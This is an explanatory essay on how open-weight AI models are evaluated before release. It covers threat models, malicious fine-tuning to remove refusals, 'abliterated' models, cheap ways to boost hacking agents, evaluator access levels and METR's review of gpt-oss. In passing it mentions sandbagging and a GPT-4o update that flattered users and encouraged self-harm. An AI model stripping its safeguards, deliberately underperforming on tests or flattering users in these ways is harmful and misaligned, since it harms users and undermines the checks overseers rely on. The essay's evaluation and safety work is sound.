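# Evaluating the capabilities of open-weight AI models before release

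## Why testing the released model is not enough

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Before publishing one, a developer may test it for dangerous capabilities, mainly the ability to help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The usual testing methods come largely from companies that keep their weights private and offer access over the internet. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* that these methods leave out risks specific to published weights. Much of the difficulty arises because the model a developer tests may differ from the version someone later misuses.

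### What weights are and what publishing them allows

A language model turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a very long calculation, and its weights are the numbers in that calculation. During training, the developer runs the model on many examples and adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. The finished weights hold what the model has learned, and they fit in a file. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for instance, has about 117 billion weights. Training it took 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The file is about 61 gibibytes, and the model runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Anyone who downloads the file gets the result of that training without paying for it.

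The US Department of Commerce's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) explains in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) that users can customise a published model in ways its developer never planned, with far less money, skill and computing power than training a new one would take. The developer can no longer control the model or see what people do with it. Users can run it on their own machines, which lets a hospital keep patient data private but also hides misuse.

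A developer cannot undo the release of an open-weight model. It can take the file down from Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, but people who already have copies can pass them on. Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. When outside testers found that an April update of GPT-4o, a closed model, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It did not have that option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

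Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports the argument of Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that capable open-weight models become harder to control because nobody can revoke or update them. Nvidia replies that the risks of misuse "are not unique to open systems". That is true, and it applies to testing too, because users also jailbreak closed models by finding wording that gets past their refusals, and some companies let customers train closed models further through an online service. But a company that finds such misuse can patch its closed model or cut off the customer. If the pre-release evaluation of an open-weight model is wrong, the developer can't recall the copies already released. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight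 models are only four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capability.

### The stages of a model and the two meanings of "base model"

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text by training on an enormous collection of it. The resulting pretrained model has absorbed a great deal of knowledge, but it tends to continue the text it is given and does not reliably do what a user asks. In post-training, the developer teaches the model to follow instructions and, in recent models, to reason at length before answering and to use tools such as a web browser. Safety training teaches the model to refuse certain requests. It can be part of post-training, as it was for OpenAI's gpt-oss. The released model is the exact version the developer publishes, with its safety training and before any user changes it.

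A helpful-only version, which is separate from this sequence, is trained to comply with requests that the released model would refuse. A developer can make one for internal testing by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data or tasks. Once the weights are public, outsiders can make one the same way.

The complaint that a developer evaluated "only the base model" can mean two different things, because many papers use "base model" for the pretrained model, while others use it for the released model before anyone has modified it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's study of its own release, uses the term in the second sense. It describes "base gpt-oss" as already trained to use a browsing tool, a skill the model acquired only in post-training.

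Testing a pretrained model can reveal a good deal of what it knows. The model has not been trained to refuse, and Casper and colleagues point to evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining. The test reveals much less about what the model can do. Given an exam question, a pretrained model may simply produce another exam question. It also lacks the practice in reasoning and tool use needed for a long task, such as breaking into a computer network. A low score may only show that the model did not attempt the task.

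The released model has all the skills it gained in post-training, but it refuses some requests, and on some tests those refusals hide its skills. Testing it unmodified also measures only the version the developer released, which users can modify from the first day.

### What a model can do and what it is inclined to do

Capability is what a model can do when someone makes a serious effort to get it to perform, while inclination, or propensity, is what it tends to do when asked. A refusal rate, the share of dangerous requests a model declines, measures inclination. Suppose two models both refuse every question about making a pathogen more dangerous, but without the refusals one could give no useful answer and the other could answer as well as a specialist. Their refusal rates are identical, and the difference in capability shows only after someone has removed the refusals.

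Developers of earlier open-weight models estimated possible harms largely by reporting refusal rates. Wallace and colleagues grant that these rates are useful but see "one key flaw" in them, which is that they describe only the released version. In their own tests, the released gpt-oss scored 0.0 on a set of questions about biological threats that require long written answers, because it refused. After the researchers fine-tuned it to remove refusals and improve its biology, it exceeded the human expert baseline. The extra biology training accounts for some of that increase, but the original score still did not measure the model's biology capabilities.

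Refusals distort some tests less than this. The other biology benchmarks in the main part of the study consist mostly of questions that look like ordinary laboratory work, and the released model generally answered them. Refusals distort results most when the questions are openly dangerous, and those are often the questions closest to the harm that evaluators care about.

A developer can still learn something from a refusal rate about people who use a model as downloaded, but it is a poor guide to anyone more determined. Casper and colleagues note that even when a model resists thousands of steps of fine-tuning, an attack of that length may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Misusers may not need to remove the refusals themselves. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* counted more than 8,000 listings on Hugging Face under "abliterated",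 a common label for models with their refusals stripped out. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains that the company tested helpful-only versions of its Inkling models before release because it could not treat refusals as a durable safeguard.

### What users gain from the weights

An affordance is something a user can do with a model. Every user of an open-weight model has more affordances than customers of a closed service usually have, and each affordance can change a test result.

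- Fine-tuning can remove refusals, and it can also add skill in a chosen field, so a score from the released model may be well below what a user can reach. When evaluators do this themselves, in a misuser's place, the practice is called malicious fine-tuning (MFT).
- Users can also compress the weights or merge two models into one. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports a warning from Microsoft and Nvidia that such changes can weaken a model's protections and leave its performance on tasks intact.
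- Many developers surround a model with filters, separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. Someone who runs the model at home can leave the filters out, so a result obtained with them switched on does not carry over.
- Tools can supply knowledge that the model lacks. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model ignorant of biological threats answered questions about them effectively once it had a text containing the answers. A test of memory alone would have missed this.
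- Scaffolding is software around a model that lets it plan, use tools, retry and work over many steps. It can turn failure at a long task into success.
- More computation per task, whether through longer reasoning or through many attempts with the best one kept, can raise a score without any change to the weights.
- A user can combine the model with others, for example by sending the harmless-looking parts of a task to a stronger closed model and leaving the rest to the open-weight one. A test of one model alone does not measure what the combination can do.

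OpenAI's model card allows a rough check on two of these affordances. The table gives gpt-oss-120b's percentage scores on three harmless tests: AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and HLE (very hard questions from many fields). The "effort" setting controls how long the model reasons before it answers.

| Test | Low effort, no tools | Low effort, with tools | High effort, no tools | High effort, with tools |
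|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 50.4 | 72.9 | 92.5 | 97.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 67.1 | 68.1 | 80.1 | 80.9 |
| HLE | 5.2 | 9.1 | 14.9 | 19.0 |

The weights are the same in every column. An evaluator who ran only the setting that uses the least compute would have reported that the model solves half of the mathematics problems, while a user with the same file could have solved nearly all of them. The gains are uneven. Tools hardly matter on the science questions, and for the smaller gpt-oss-20b, access to a terminal at low effort even lowered the programming contest rating from 1366 to 1251. The effects on dangerous tasks seem unlikely to be more regular. MIRI (2024), a research institute concerned with risks from advanced AI, pointed out that prompting, scaffolding and fine-tuning raise the capabilities models display in ways that are hard to predict. Evaluators therefore have to try the affordances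 and measure the effect. Getting a model to perform as well as it can on a task is called elicitation.

### Where the idea came from

The argument entered US policy through NTIA's public consultation on widely available model weights, which opened in February 2024 and received 332 comments. In its comment, dated 27 March, OpenAI (2024) wrote that testing conditions should ideally "reflect the range of ways that downstream actors can modify the model", including by fine-tuning. It added that malicious users who have the weights can often remove the safeguards. OpenAI also described working with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were using its models, and argued that this would have been impossible if the hackers had been running the models on their own hardware.

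OpenAI sold access to closed models, and parts of the comment defend that business model, but its point about testing doesn't depend on those parts. OpenAI limited the testing to a "reasonable range" of modifications that a malicious party could "feasibly" make, without saying how to decide what is reasonable or feasible. It also wanted catastrophic risk assessments only for highly capable models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more to create, because testing could take up a substantial part of a small developer's budget. Sixteen months later, OpenAI quoted the passage about testing in the gpt-oss model card to explain why it had fine-tuned its own model the way an attacker might.

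NTIA's July 2024 report follows an October 2023 executive order in defining dual-use foundation models to include any large general-purpose model that "could be easily modified" to perform well at seriously dangerous tasks. Adding safeguards does not exempt a model. The agency was vaguer about testing. In its *Recommendations*, it advised the government to set criteria for which models should undergo tests before their weights become widely available, with "the complete spectrum of model uses in mind". Its examples were deployment by developers, distribution by hosting platforms and use by businesses, but not modification by a misuser, so OpenAI's comment is a more useful guide to test design.

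NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting weights at the time or to rule out restrictions later. It also noted that most research examines models that are already public, so proof of a danger might arrive only after the release that created it. Testing modified versions before release is one way to get some of that evidence earlier.

### The order of the work

Nobody can test every modification, so evaluators must first choose which ones to test. They base this choice on a threat model, a stated assumption about who would misuse the model, for what, and with what skill, data and money. The threat model also determines what access evaluators need, because an evaluator who has only a chat window cannot imitate an attacker who fine-tunes the weights.

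The developer runs the tests third and decides whether to release the model last. To decide, it needs a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which it must act differently. It also needs a safety margin, the distance between the measured capability and the threshold, to cover errors in the tests and improvements that users make later. It may consider absolute risk, the harm a model makes possible regardless of what else is available, or marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. The developer should fix the threshold before testing begins, because once it has seen the result, it can always set the threshold just above it.

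## Choosing which users and budgets to imitate

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide from the US standards agency, attributes misuse risk partly to the motivations, resources and constraints of malicious actors. A threat model for an open-weight model should therefore describe a person or group's goal, expertise, data, computing budget and time in enough detail for evaluators to imitate them.

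### What goes into a threat model

The goal comes first because most of the other choices depend on it. OpenAI's threshold for "High" biological capability concerns a model helping a novice create a known biological threat. In cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues expect most catastrophic harm to come from advanced attackers who use AI to expand operations they already know how to run. An evaluator worried about the novice would test whether the model can replace a specialist's advice, while one worried about the advanced attacker would mainly test whether it can carry out a long operation with little supervision.

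Expertise includes knowledge of the harmful field and skill in training models, and one person need not have both. An engineer who knows no biology could fine-tune a model on biology data and put it online for a novice to download. Evaluators who imitated only the novice would miss this possibility.

It is harder to decide what data to assume an attacker has, because it could range from only public papers to years of laboratory records. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much the need to obtain training data would hinder attackers.

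The computing budget limits how long an attacker can fine-tune a model and how many attempts they can make. Evaluators can state it in GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour's use of one of the chips that run these models). Time is a separate limit, because people also need it to collect data, study failures and try again. Evaluators tend to have less time than attackers, who can keep working on a downloaded model for years. Before the gpt-oss release, OpenAI considered only outside recommendations that it could carry out in 14 business days, according to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.

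The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also says that elicitation must match both the capabilities of potential misusers and the model's expected use, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). But NIST warns that organisations may be unable to reproduce a malicious actor's resources, time, infrastructure or niche expertise, and that realistic imitation can be dangerous or unethical. For example, an evaluator can't make a pathogen to check whether the model's advice works, so the threat model should also record the limits of the imitation.

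### The adversary OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss

For gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues assumed an adversary with strong skills and infrastructure for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good attempts at tasks. This adversary can collect data in the harmful field and spend a seven-figure dollar sum on GPU-hours, but lacks the expertise and computing power to train a model as capable as gpt-oss from scratch.

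The last condition seems sensible, since a group that could build such a model itself would gain little from the release. But it doesn't fit well with the seven-figure budget. If a GPU-hour costs $2.50, the 2.1 million hours used to train gpt-oss-120b would cost $5.25 million, which an adversary at the upper end of that budget could afford. The adversary would still lack OpenAI's expertise and data, and the money for failed experiments.

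OpenAI imitated this adversary using some internal biology datasets and its own training software, which is probably better than what most outsiders have. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of the data probably takes more expertise than a novice has, so the results help estimate an upper bound on the help a novice could get. The imitation may have been too weak in other respects, because the training data was fairly small and the hacking exercises included no real-world zero-days (flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about). The fine-tuned model stayed below OpenAI's High threshold.

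METR reviewed the method and asked OpenAI to state its assumptions about the computing, expertise and data available to attackers with few resources. OpenAI reports that it clarified them after the outside review. METR notes in a footnote that the threat model still leaves out actors with more resources who may accidentally raise the model's dangerous capabilities. Its example is a biology start-up that does major retraining and then releases the new weights.

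Wallace and colleagues recognised that training for harmless purposes, such as general science, can also add dangerous skills. But they tested only what their assumed adversary might do, and mainly with reinforcement learning. A company might instead continue pretraining on a large private collection of laboratory data. The researchers list additional pretraining as one method that could have raised their scores further. They have some indirect evidence against quick gains from it, because gpt-oss, which was trained on reduced biology data, performed about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model trained without that reduction. But the reduction only halved several datasets, so undoing it would be a much smaller change than adding data no public model has seen.

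The start-up's version would also give later misusers a better starting point, because someone with a few hundred dollars could fine-tune it to remove any remaining refusals and benefit from all the retraining the company had paid for. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, sometimes across jurisdictions. Each party may spend less than OpenAI assumed, while their combined work goes beyond anything OpenAI tested. NIST wants companies that adapt a model to manage the misuse risks of their own versions, but its guidelines are voluntary. The original developer could add a well-funded, well-meaning retrainer to its threat model. If it can't afford to test this case, it should state that its results don't cover heavily retrained versions.

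### What eight GPU-hours can buy

Attackers can also achieve a lot with very little money. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measured how far an attacker could improve a hacking agent with 8 H100 GPU-hours. The agent was a language model with scaffolding for running commands and reading their output. The researchers allowed the attacker no expert help, outside information or stronger model, so that any improvement would come from the model itself.

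Cybersecurity suits this kind of improvement because an attacker can usually tell at once whether an attempt worked. The researchers studied five ways to use the budget.

| Method | What the attacker does | Computing needed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | Runs the agent on the same task until it succeeds | 8 GPU-hours allow up to 33 attempts of 20 rounds |
| More rounds | Lets the agent take more steps in one attempt | 2.53 GPU-hours for 40 rounds, after which gains stop |
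| Prompt refinement | Has the model study its last failure and write advice for its next attempt | 8 GPU-hours allow up to 15 attempts |
| Self-training | Fine-tunes the model on its own successes at practice tasks | 7.1 GPU-hours, including 4.3 for fine-tuning |
| Workflow refinement | Has the model redesign its scaffolding and keeps the version that does best on practice tasks | About 2 GPU-hours per redesign, plus a final test |

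The model was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model for programming. The benchmark, InterCode CTF, contains 100 "capture the flag" exercises from a competition for high-school students. In each exercise, the solver breaks a code or exploits a flaw to find a hidden piece of text. The researchers dropped 10 unsolvable exercises, used 54 for practice and kept 36 for the test.

The original agent solved 58% of the test exercises in a single attempt. With 8 GPU-hours, prompt refinement raised the success rate by more than 40% in relative terms, to above 81%. The computing cost less than $36 at the cloud prices the researchers used.

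This compares one attempt with as many as 15, so much of the gain comes from trying again. The paper's appendix allows a fairer comparison because it gives results for both methods after the same number of attempts. After five attempts, an average of 8.0 exercises remained unsolved with prompt refinement and 8.9 with plain repetition. After ten, the averages were 6.7 and 7.0. Wei and colleagues rate prompt refinement as the method with the highest risk potential, but by the tenth attempt it had almost no advantage over repetition.

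The benefit of fine-tuning is less clear. The researchers trained the model on 33 of its own successful attempts and report that it did better on the test exercises. Yet in their analysis of failures, the model left slightly more exercises unsolved per run after this training, 16.8 compared with 16.2 before. An evaluator who treated fine-tuning as the only serious attack would have missed the larger and cheaper gains from repeated attempts.

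An attacker can retry only as often as the target allows. They can reset a program on their own computer and try again indefinitely, whereas a live login page may lock the account after a few failures. Wei and colleagues call for separate risk assessments for the two situations. Wallace and colleagues similarly argue that hundreds of attempts may be practical for someone searching open-source code for flaws but would probably deter an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. A threat model for cyberattacks should therefore specify how many attempts the attacker gets.

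The 40% figure comes from one model and 36 fairly easy exercises. On Cybench, a set of 40 exercises from four other competitions, the same agent failed an average of 37.4 in a single attempt of 20 rounds. The 40% figure is weak evidence of how much 8 GPU-hours would add on tasks the model can barely do. It could also understate the danger, because the researchers used simple methods and left out web browsing, hints written by people and reinforcement learning. The $36 covers the chips but not the work of building the system. At a minimum, Wei and colleagues want evaluators to increase the number of attempts and rounds until the score stops rising, and to show that it has.

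### Comparing the two budgets

OpenAI and Wei's group both fine-tuned an open-weight model, but Wei's group assumed an attacker with 8 GPU-hours, while OpenAI assumed one with a seven-figure budget. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, $1 million, the smallest seven-figure sum, buys 400,000 hours, so two fine-tuning studies may differ 50,000-fold in compute. At the roughly $4.50 per hour that Wei's group used, the ratio would still be about 28,000.

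These numbers compare spending, which grows much faster than capability. In Wei's experiments, each further attempt added less than the one before. OpenAI's seven-figure budget is also its assumption about what an adversary could afford, and its own training runs may have cost a different amount.

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure the effort of modifying a model. Casper and colleagues list tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), training steps, computing and effort among the measures in use. Evaluators can report several of these together. They should report GPU-hours with the chip type and assumed price, and the number of training examples with their source. The number of attempts per task and the days of staff time also matter, since more of either can achieve more with a small computing budget.

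### The strongest plausible attacker or a typical one

Evaluators have limited budgets, so they must choose which users to imitate. The argument for imitating the strongest plausible attacker is that open weights are easy to copy, so one skilled group can make a more dangerous version and publish it for everyone else to use. If evaluators with ample money, skill and data try hard to push a model over the threshold and fail, weaker attackers who use similar methods will probably fail too. This inference fails if the evaluators missed a method that works or lacked useful data that an attacker has.

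A high score in the same test is harder to interpret. It shows that someone with those means could reach the dangerous level, but it doesn't show how many people have the means or would want to use them. NIST also points out that bad actors may already have tools that serve them better than the model would.

Testing with a typical misuser's resources, such as public data and a few tens of dollars of computing, gives a better idea of how widely a dangerous capability would spread. If the model crosses the threshold in this test, the developer has strong evidence of danger and does not need a million-dollar experiment to confirm it. A low score is weak evidence of safety, given how much Wei's group gained for less than $36.

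Evaluators can reasonably start with cheap tests to limit costs. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) consider how much testing European regulators can reasonably demand, and propose moving from cheap tests to more demanding ones if the results are unclear or suggest higher risk. A cheap test can be enough if the model fails a task that has been made easier than it would be in reality. For example, a model that cannot exploit a software flaw after evaluators have shown it the faulty lines of code is unlikely to find and exploit one unaided. For open-weight models, evaluators should remove refusals even for this first test.

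Mougan and colleagues also count open release among the early signs of risk that can guide the choice of evaluation. A developer planning such a release could start with a typical misuser's budget. If the model crosses the threshold, the developer can stop there. If not, the developer should raise the budget in steps until it reaches that of the strongest plausible attacker. The intermediate results show whether the score is still rising at the largest budget. If it is, the evaluators have not found the model's limit, and users who keep improving the model after release may raise its performance further.

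## Getting the access evaluators need

After an open-weight release, attackers can run the model with whatever data, tools and other models they can obtain. Before the release, outside evaluators have only what the developer gives them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that these evaluators often get limited use of the model, little information about it and days rather than weeks to do the work. The developer's own staff are better placed, but they can also run short of time, computing power or accounts with competitors.

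### What each test requires

The table lists what users can do with an open-weight model, what evaluators need to test it, and what they can't conclude without it.

| What users can do | What evaluators need | What they cannot conclude without it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove refusals | A helpful-only version, or the weights to make one | Whether a low score reflects refusal or inability |
| Add skill by fine-tuning | The weights, or a fine-tuning service that accepts custom data and supports reinforcement learning | How capable a skilled user could make the model |
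| Compress, edit or merge the weights | The weights | Whether refusals and dangerous skills survive these changes |
| Read or alter the model's internal calculations | Token probabilities and internal activations | How likely a rare success is, or whether the model has knowledge that its answers don't show |
| Add tools and scaffolding | Tool software and a sandbox (an isolated computer environment) | Whether the model failed a long task for lack of ability or for lack of tools |
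| Combine the model with others | Accounts with other model providers | What the combination can do |
| Let the model reason longer and try more often | Computing power and high usage limits | Whether the score has stopped rising |
| Keep improving the model for months | Time to build, repair and repeat tests | Whether a low score reflects the model's limit or a hurried test |
| Share discoveries about the model | Information on training data, earlier results and known failures | Whether a high score reflects skill or memorised answers, and which weaknesses the tests missed |

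The weights cover the first four rows, because an evaluator who has them can remove refusals, fine-tune the model and read its internal calculations. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore calls for full access to weights and internal states in audits of open-weight systems, and treats worst-case fine-tuning tests as necessary before release. The weights don't come with the software for such tests, though. Casper and colleagues note that little infrastructure exists for testing modified models, so evaluators may have to build their own first.

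Token probabilities make some tests more precise. Before writing each token, a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token. An evaluator who sees only the finished text has to repeat a question many times to estimate how often the model answers correctly. If a model succeeds once in 500 attempts, a test of 20 attempts will usually record no success. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, explain that the probabilities let evaluators estimate reliably from fewer runs, and they count this among the easier improvements developers could make. Token probabilities probably help most with short answers, since a model can reach the same long answer by many routes.

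Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes while producing an answer. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have access to them, partly to check for sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly on a test.

Knowing how a model was trained can change how evaluators interpret its score. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of GPT-4 drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams. Researchers presented this as a striking ability, but people had already posted collections of TikZ animals online, and the model may have trained on them. A model that correctly answers a published virology question may also have seen it in training. Evaluators can also use information about training to decide what to test. If they know that the developer filtered biology out of the training data, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, they can try training the model on it.

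Short deadlines limit what evaluators can do with any kind of access. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods, build scaffolding for the particular model or rerun failed tests. The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

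### From black-box audits to levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorted auditors' access into types, using terms borrowed from security and software testing. At that time, outside evaluators of the leading closed models mostly had black-box access, meaning they could send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as token probabilities. White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights and activations, and allows fine-tuning. The paper also introduced "outside-the-box" access, which is access to documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results.

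They argue mainly that black-box testers can show that a failure exists by finding an input that triggers it, but can't show that no such input exists, because there are far too many possible inputs to search. White-box methods search more efficiently and find different kinds of failure. Evaluators can also fine-tune a model to check for harmful abilities that developers tried to train out, since a small number of new examples can bring them back.

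The 2024 paper also gives a reason to ask for more than the weights. Fine-tuning depends on precisely configured code and settings, which a developer may have spent weeks or months choosing. An evaluator who has to guess them may fine-tune the model badly and conclude that it can't improve. OpenAI records that, during the work on gpt-oss, its team also consulted colleagues on the best settings and changed its own where necessary.

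*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, also from 2024, is more favourable to black-box testing and treats it as the minimum for an informative audit. According to the paper, black-box testing works on any kind of model, carries fewer risks than deeper access, and produces results that match how the system would behave in practice. The paper leaves open when auditors need deeper access. Open release seems a clear case, because "in practice" then includes versions that users have modified, and a black-box test of the original may not reflect their behaviour at all.

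Charnock and colleagues published their taxonomy in January 2026, partly because the EU code calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. They distinguish model access, model information and the evaluation time frame, and combine these into three levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box, including helpful-only versions, copies from earlier in training, visible reasoning and the option to switch filters off | Fine-tuning on custom data, token probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens, and the filters' responses | Full activations and gradients, fine-tuning with a custom loss function, and direct access to the filters |
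| Model information | Topics included in and excluded from training, standing instructions, available tools, summary statements about internal tests, and details of safeguards | Tool configurations and detailed descriptions of internal test methods | Detailed breakdown of training data, full internal reports and transcripts, and scaffolding design |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
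| Suggested use | Minor updates or models that pose little risk | Significant jumps in capability | Larger jumps, or releases that depend on the test results |

(Gradients show how a small change to each weight would affect the result. A loss function is the formula for the error that training tries to reduce.)

Charnock and colleagues match the levels to three standards in the EU code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. They consider AL2 clearly within reach for the leading companies today. A company need not offer the same level of model access, information and time, and more of one can partly make up for less of another. For example, token probabilities let evaluators get more from a short test. But extra documents are of little use to evaluators who have no time to read them, and even the full training data may not help a black-box tester find a hidden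 trigger in the model.

The levels suit closed models better than open-weight ones. AL1 leaves out fine-tuning, which may be acceptable for a minor update to a closed model but not for one to an open-weight model, which is as easy to fine-tune as any other release. In a footnote, Charnock and colleagues say that fine-tuning access is especially valuable for models that users can modify, and they cite an AI Evaluator Forum standard that recommends it whenever users can fine-tune. AL2 should therefore be the minimum for an open-weight release. Even AL2 may not be enough to imitate the adversary that OpenAI assumed, who relies on reinforcement learning. For that, evaluators must supply tasks and a way to score attempts as well as data. The levels don't mention reinforcement learning separately, and the closest item is the custom loss function in AL3.

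In 2024, Casper's group classed all fine-tuning as white-box access, but the 2026 taxonomy classes fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box. Evaluators who report "grey-box access" should therefore say whether they could fine-tune the model.

How far to trust an evaluation depends on more than the evaluators' access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate scale of four AI Assurance Levels for the confidence an audit can support. At the lower levels, auditors depend more on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at the first level and say that the top two aren't yet feasible.

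### METR's review of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method for malicious fine-tuning. METR helped judge whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b past OpenAI's thresholds for dangerous capability, but did not test the model.

METR says it initially received an early draft of OpenAI's paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from tests of a maliciously fine-tuned o4-mini. It was therefore reading about the method as applied to a different model from gpt-oss-120b. The reviewers could also question the researchers in a session that OpenAI says lasted an hour. OpenAI then ran its experiments on gpt-oss-120b, taking the reviewers' recommendations into account.

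OpenAI's guidelines restricted those recommendations to better elicitation and additional tests. METR did not judge the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release it. Each recommendation had to be relevant to catastrophic risk, and OpenAI had to be able to carry it out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. A deadline like this keeps reviewers practical, but it also excludes slow methods, even important ones. A proposal to spend three months collecting laboratory data would have been out of scope, although an attacker could do that after release.

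METR made 17 recommendations. Seven concerned elicitation, six concerned additional tests, one was a low-priority safeguard and three were requests for information. It marked six of the 17 as highly urgent:

- more checks on ProtocolQA, a test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures
- fine-tuning on biology data that more closely resembles ProtocolQA
- graphs of how scores rise with more computation at the time of the test
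- refusal rates before and after fine-tuning, with refusals separated from failures of ability
- clearer assumptions about attackers with few resources
- clear criteria for classifying a model as High capability

ProtocolQA appears so often because OpenAI's o3, a closed model that was already close to the High threshold, had beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests but not on ProtocolQA, the fourth. A model's ProtocolQA score might therefore decide its classification. The review led OpenAI to correct an earlier version of the test, which had overestimated performance, and to retest all the models.

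METR and OpenAI count the adopted recommendations differently. METR says that OpenAI reported adopting 9 of METR's 17 recommendations, but METR's own table adds up to 8. The request for clear criteria would account for the difference, since OpenAI lists it as implemented and METR calls it only partly addressed. In its model card, OpenAI counts all the reviewers together and reports acting on 11 of 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had labelled highly urgent. These totals don't fit METR's either. Subtracting METR's 17 recommendations from the 22 leaves five for the other reviewers, but subtracting METR's six urgent ones from the 12 leaves six urgent ones for them. OpenAI may have grouped or labelled some recommendations differently.

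The model card's appendix explains why OpenAI declined three of the urgent recommendations, without saying who made them.

| Recommendation | OpenAI's reason for declining |
|---|---|
| Run every test with scaffolding that makes several attempts and keeps the best | It had partly done such experiments elsewhere and expected little gain from repeating every test |
| Drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly | The test gave a safety signal that no other test provided, and wider changes to the criteria were out of scope for this release |
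| Measure how well the open-weight model could fill in where closed models refuse | Closed models rarely refused the harmless stand-in tasks, so the comparison would reveal little about real malicious ones |

The second refusal looks right, since removing an imperfect test would have left a gap. The third is weaker, because if the stand-in tasks are too harmless to provoke refusals, they can't show whether the combination is dangerous, and the evaluators need different tasks.

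The thresholds remained the main disagreement. The model card includes expert baselines for several biology tests. For one of them, TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI calls the 80th-percentile expert score of 36.4% an indicative threshold. The card doesn't specify which baselines a model would have to exceed to count as High. OpenAI first told METR that it decides through "a holistic process". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning thresholds fixed in advance. It didn't disclose the thresholds, its reasons for them, or how it had registered them. METR could therefore comment on how OpenAI measured the model but couldn't check the results against the thresholds. As a compromise, METR suggests that developers give outside reviewers concrete thresholds before testing starts.

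METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's approval before publication. OpenAI treats the content of drafts as confidential, so it asked METR to remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper from a passage about the thresholds. METR made the edit and disclosed it, and says the edit did not change its conclusions. The disclosure helps readers, but they still can't judge whether the removed text mattered.

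A review like this can catch a faulty test or a gap in the training data before it affects the result. It can't confirm that the developer ran the experiments as described or reveal a capability that the developer's method missed. SecureBio had more access, because it tested an adversarially fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b directly, using benchmarks, biological design problems, agent tasks and manual probing. It found that this version generally did better than an unmodified DeepSeek R1-0528, then a leading open-weight model, but was less reliable than o3. The model card doesn't mention any fine-tuning by SecureBio, so SecureBio's result also depends on how well OpenAI had trained the model.

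### Giving access without giving up control

Charnock and colleagues describe two main reasons for developers to limit access. Evaluators might leak or misuse what they receive, and a company may lack the staff to support them. An evaluator could use a helpful-only version of a model in a real cyberattack, and one who works for several companies could carry know-how from one to another. Long evaluations can also delay a release. On leaks, Casper's group argued in 2024 that employees may be the greater risk, because AI companies regularly hire each other's researchers.

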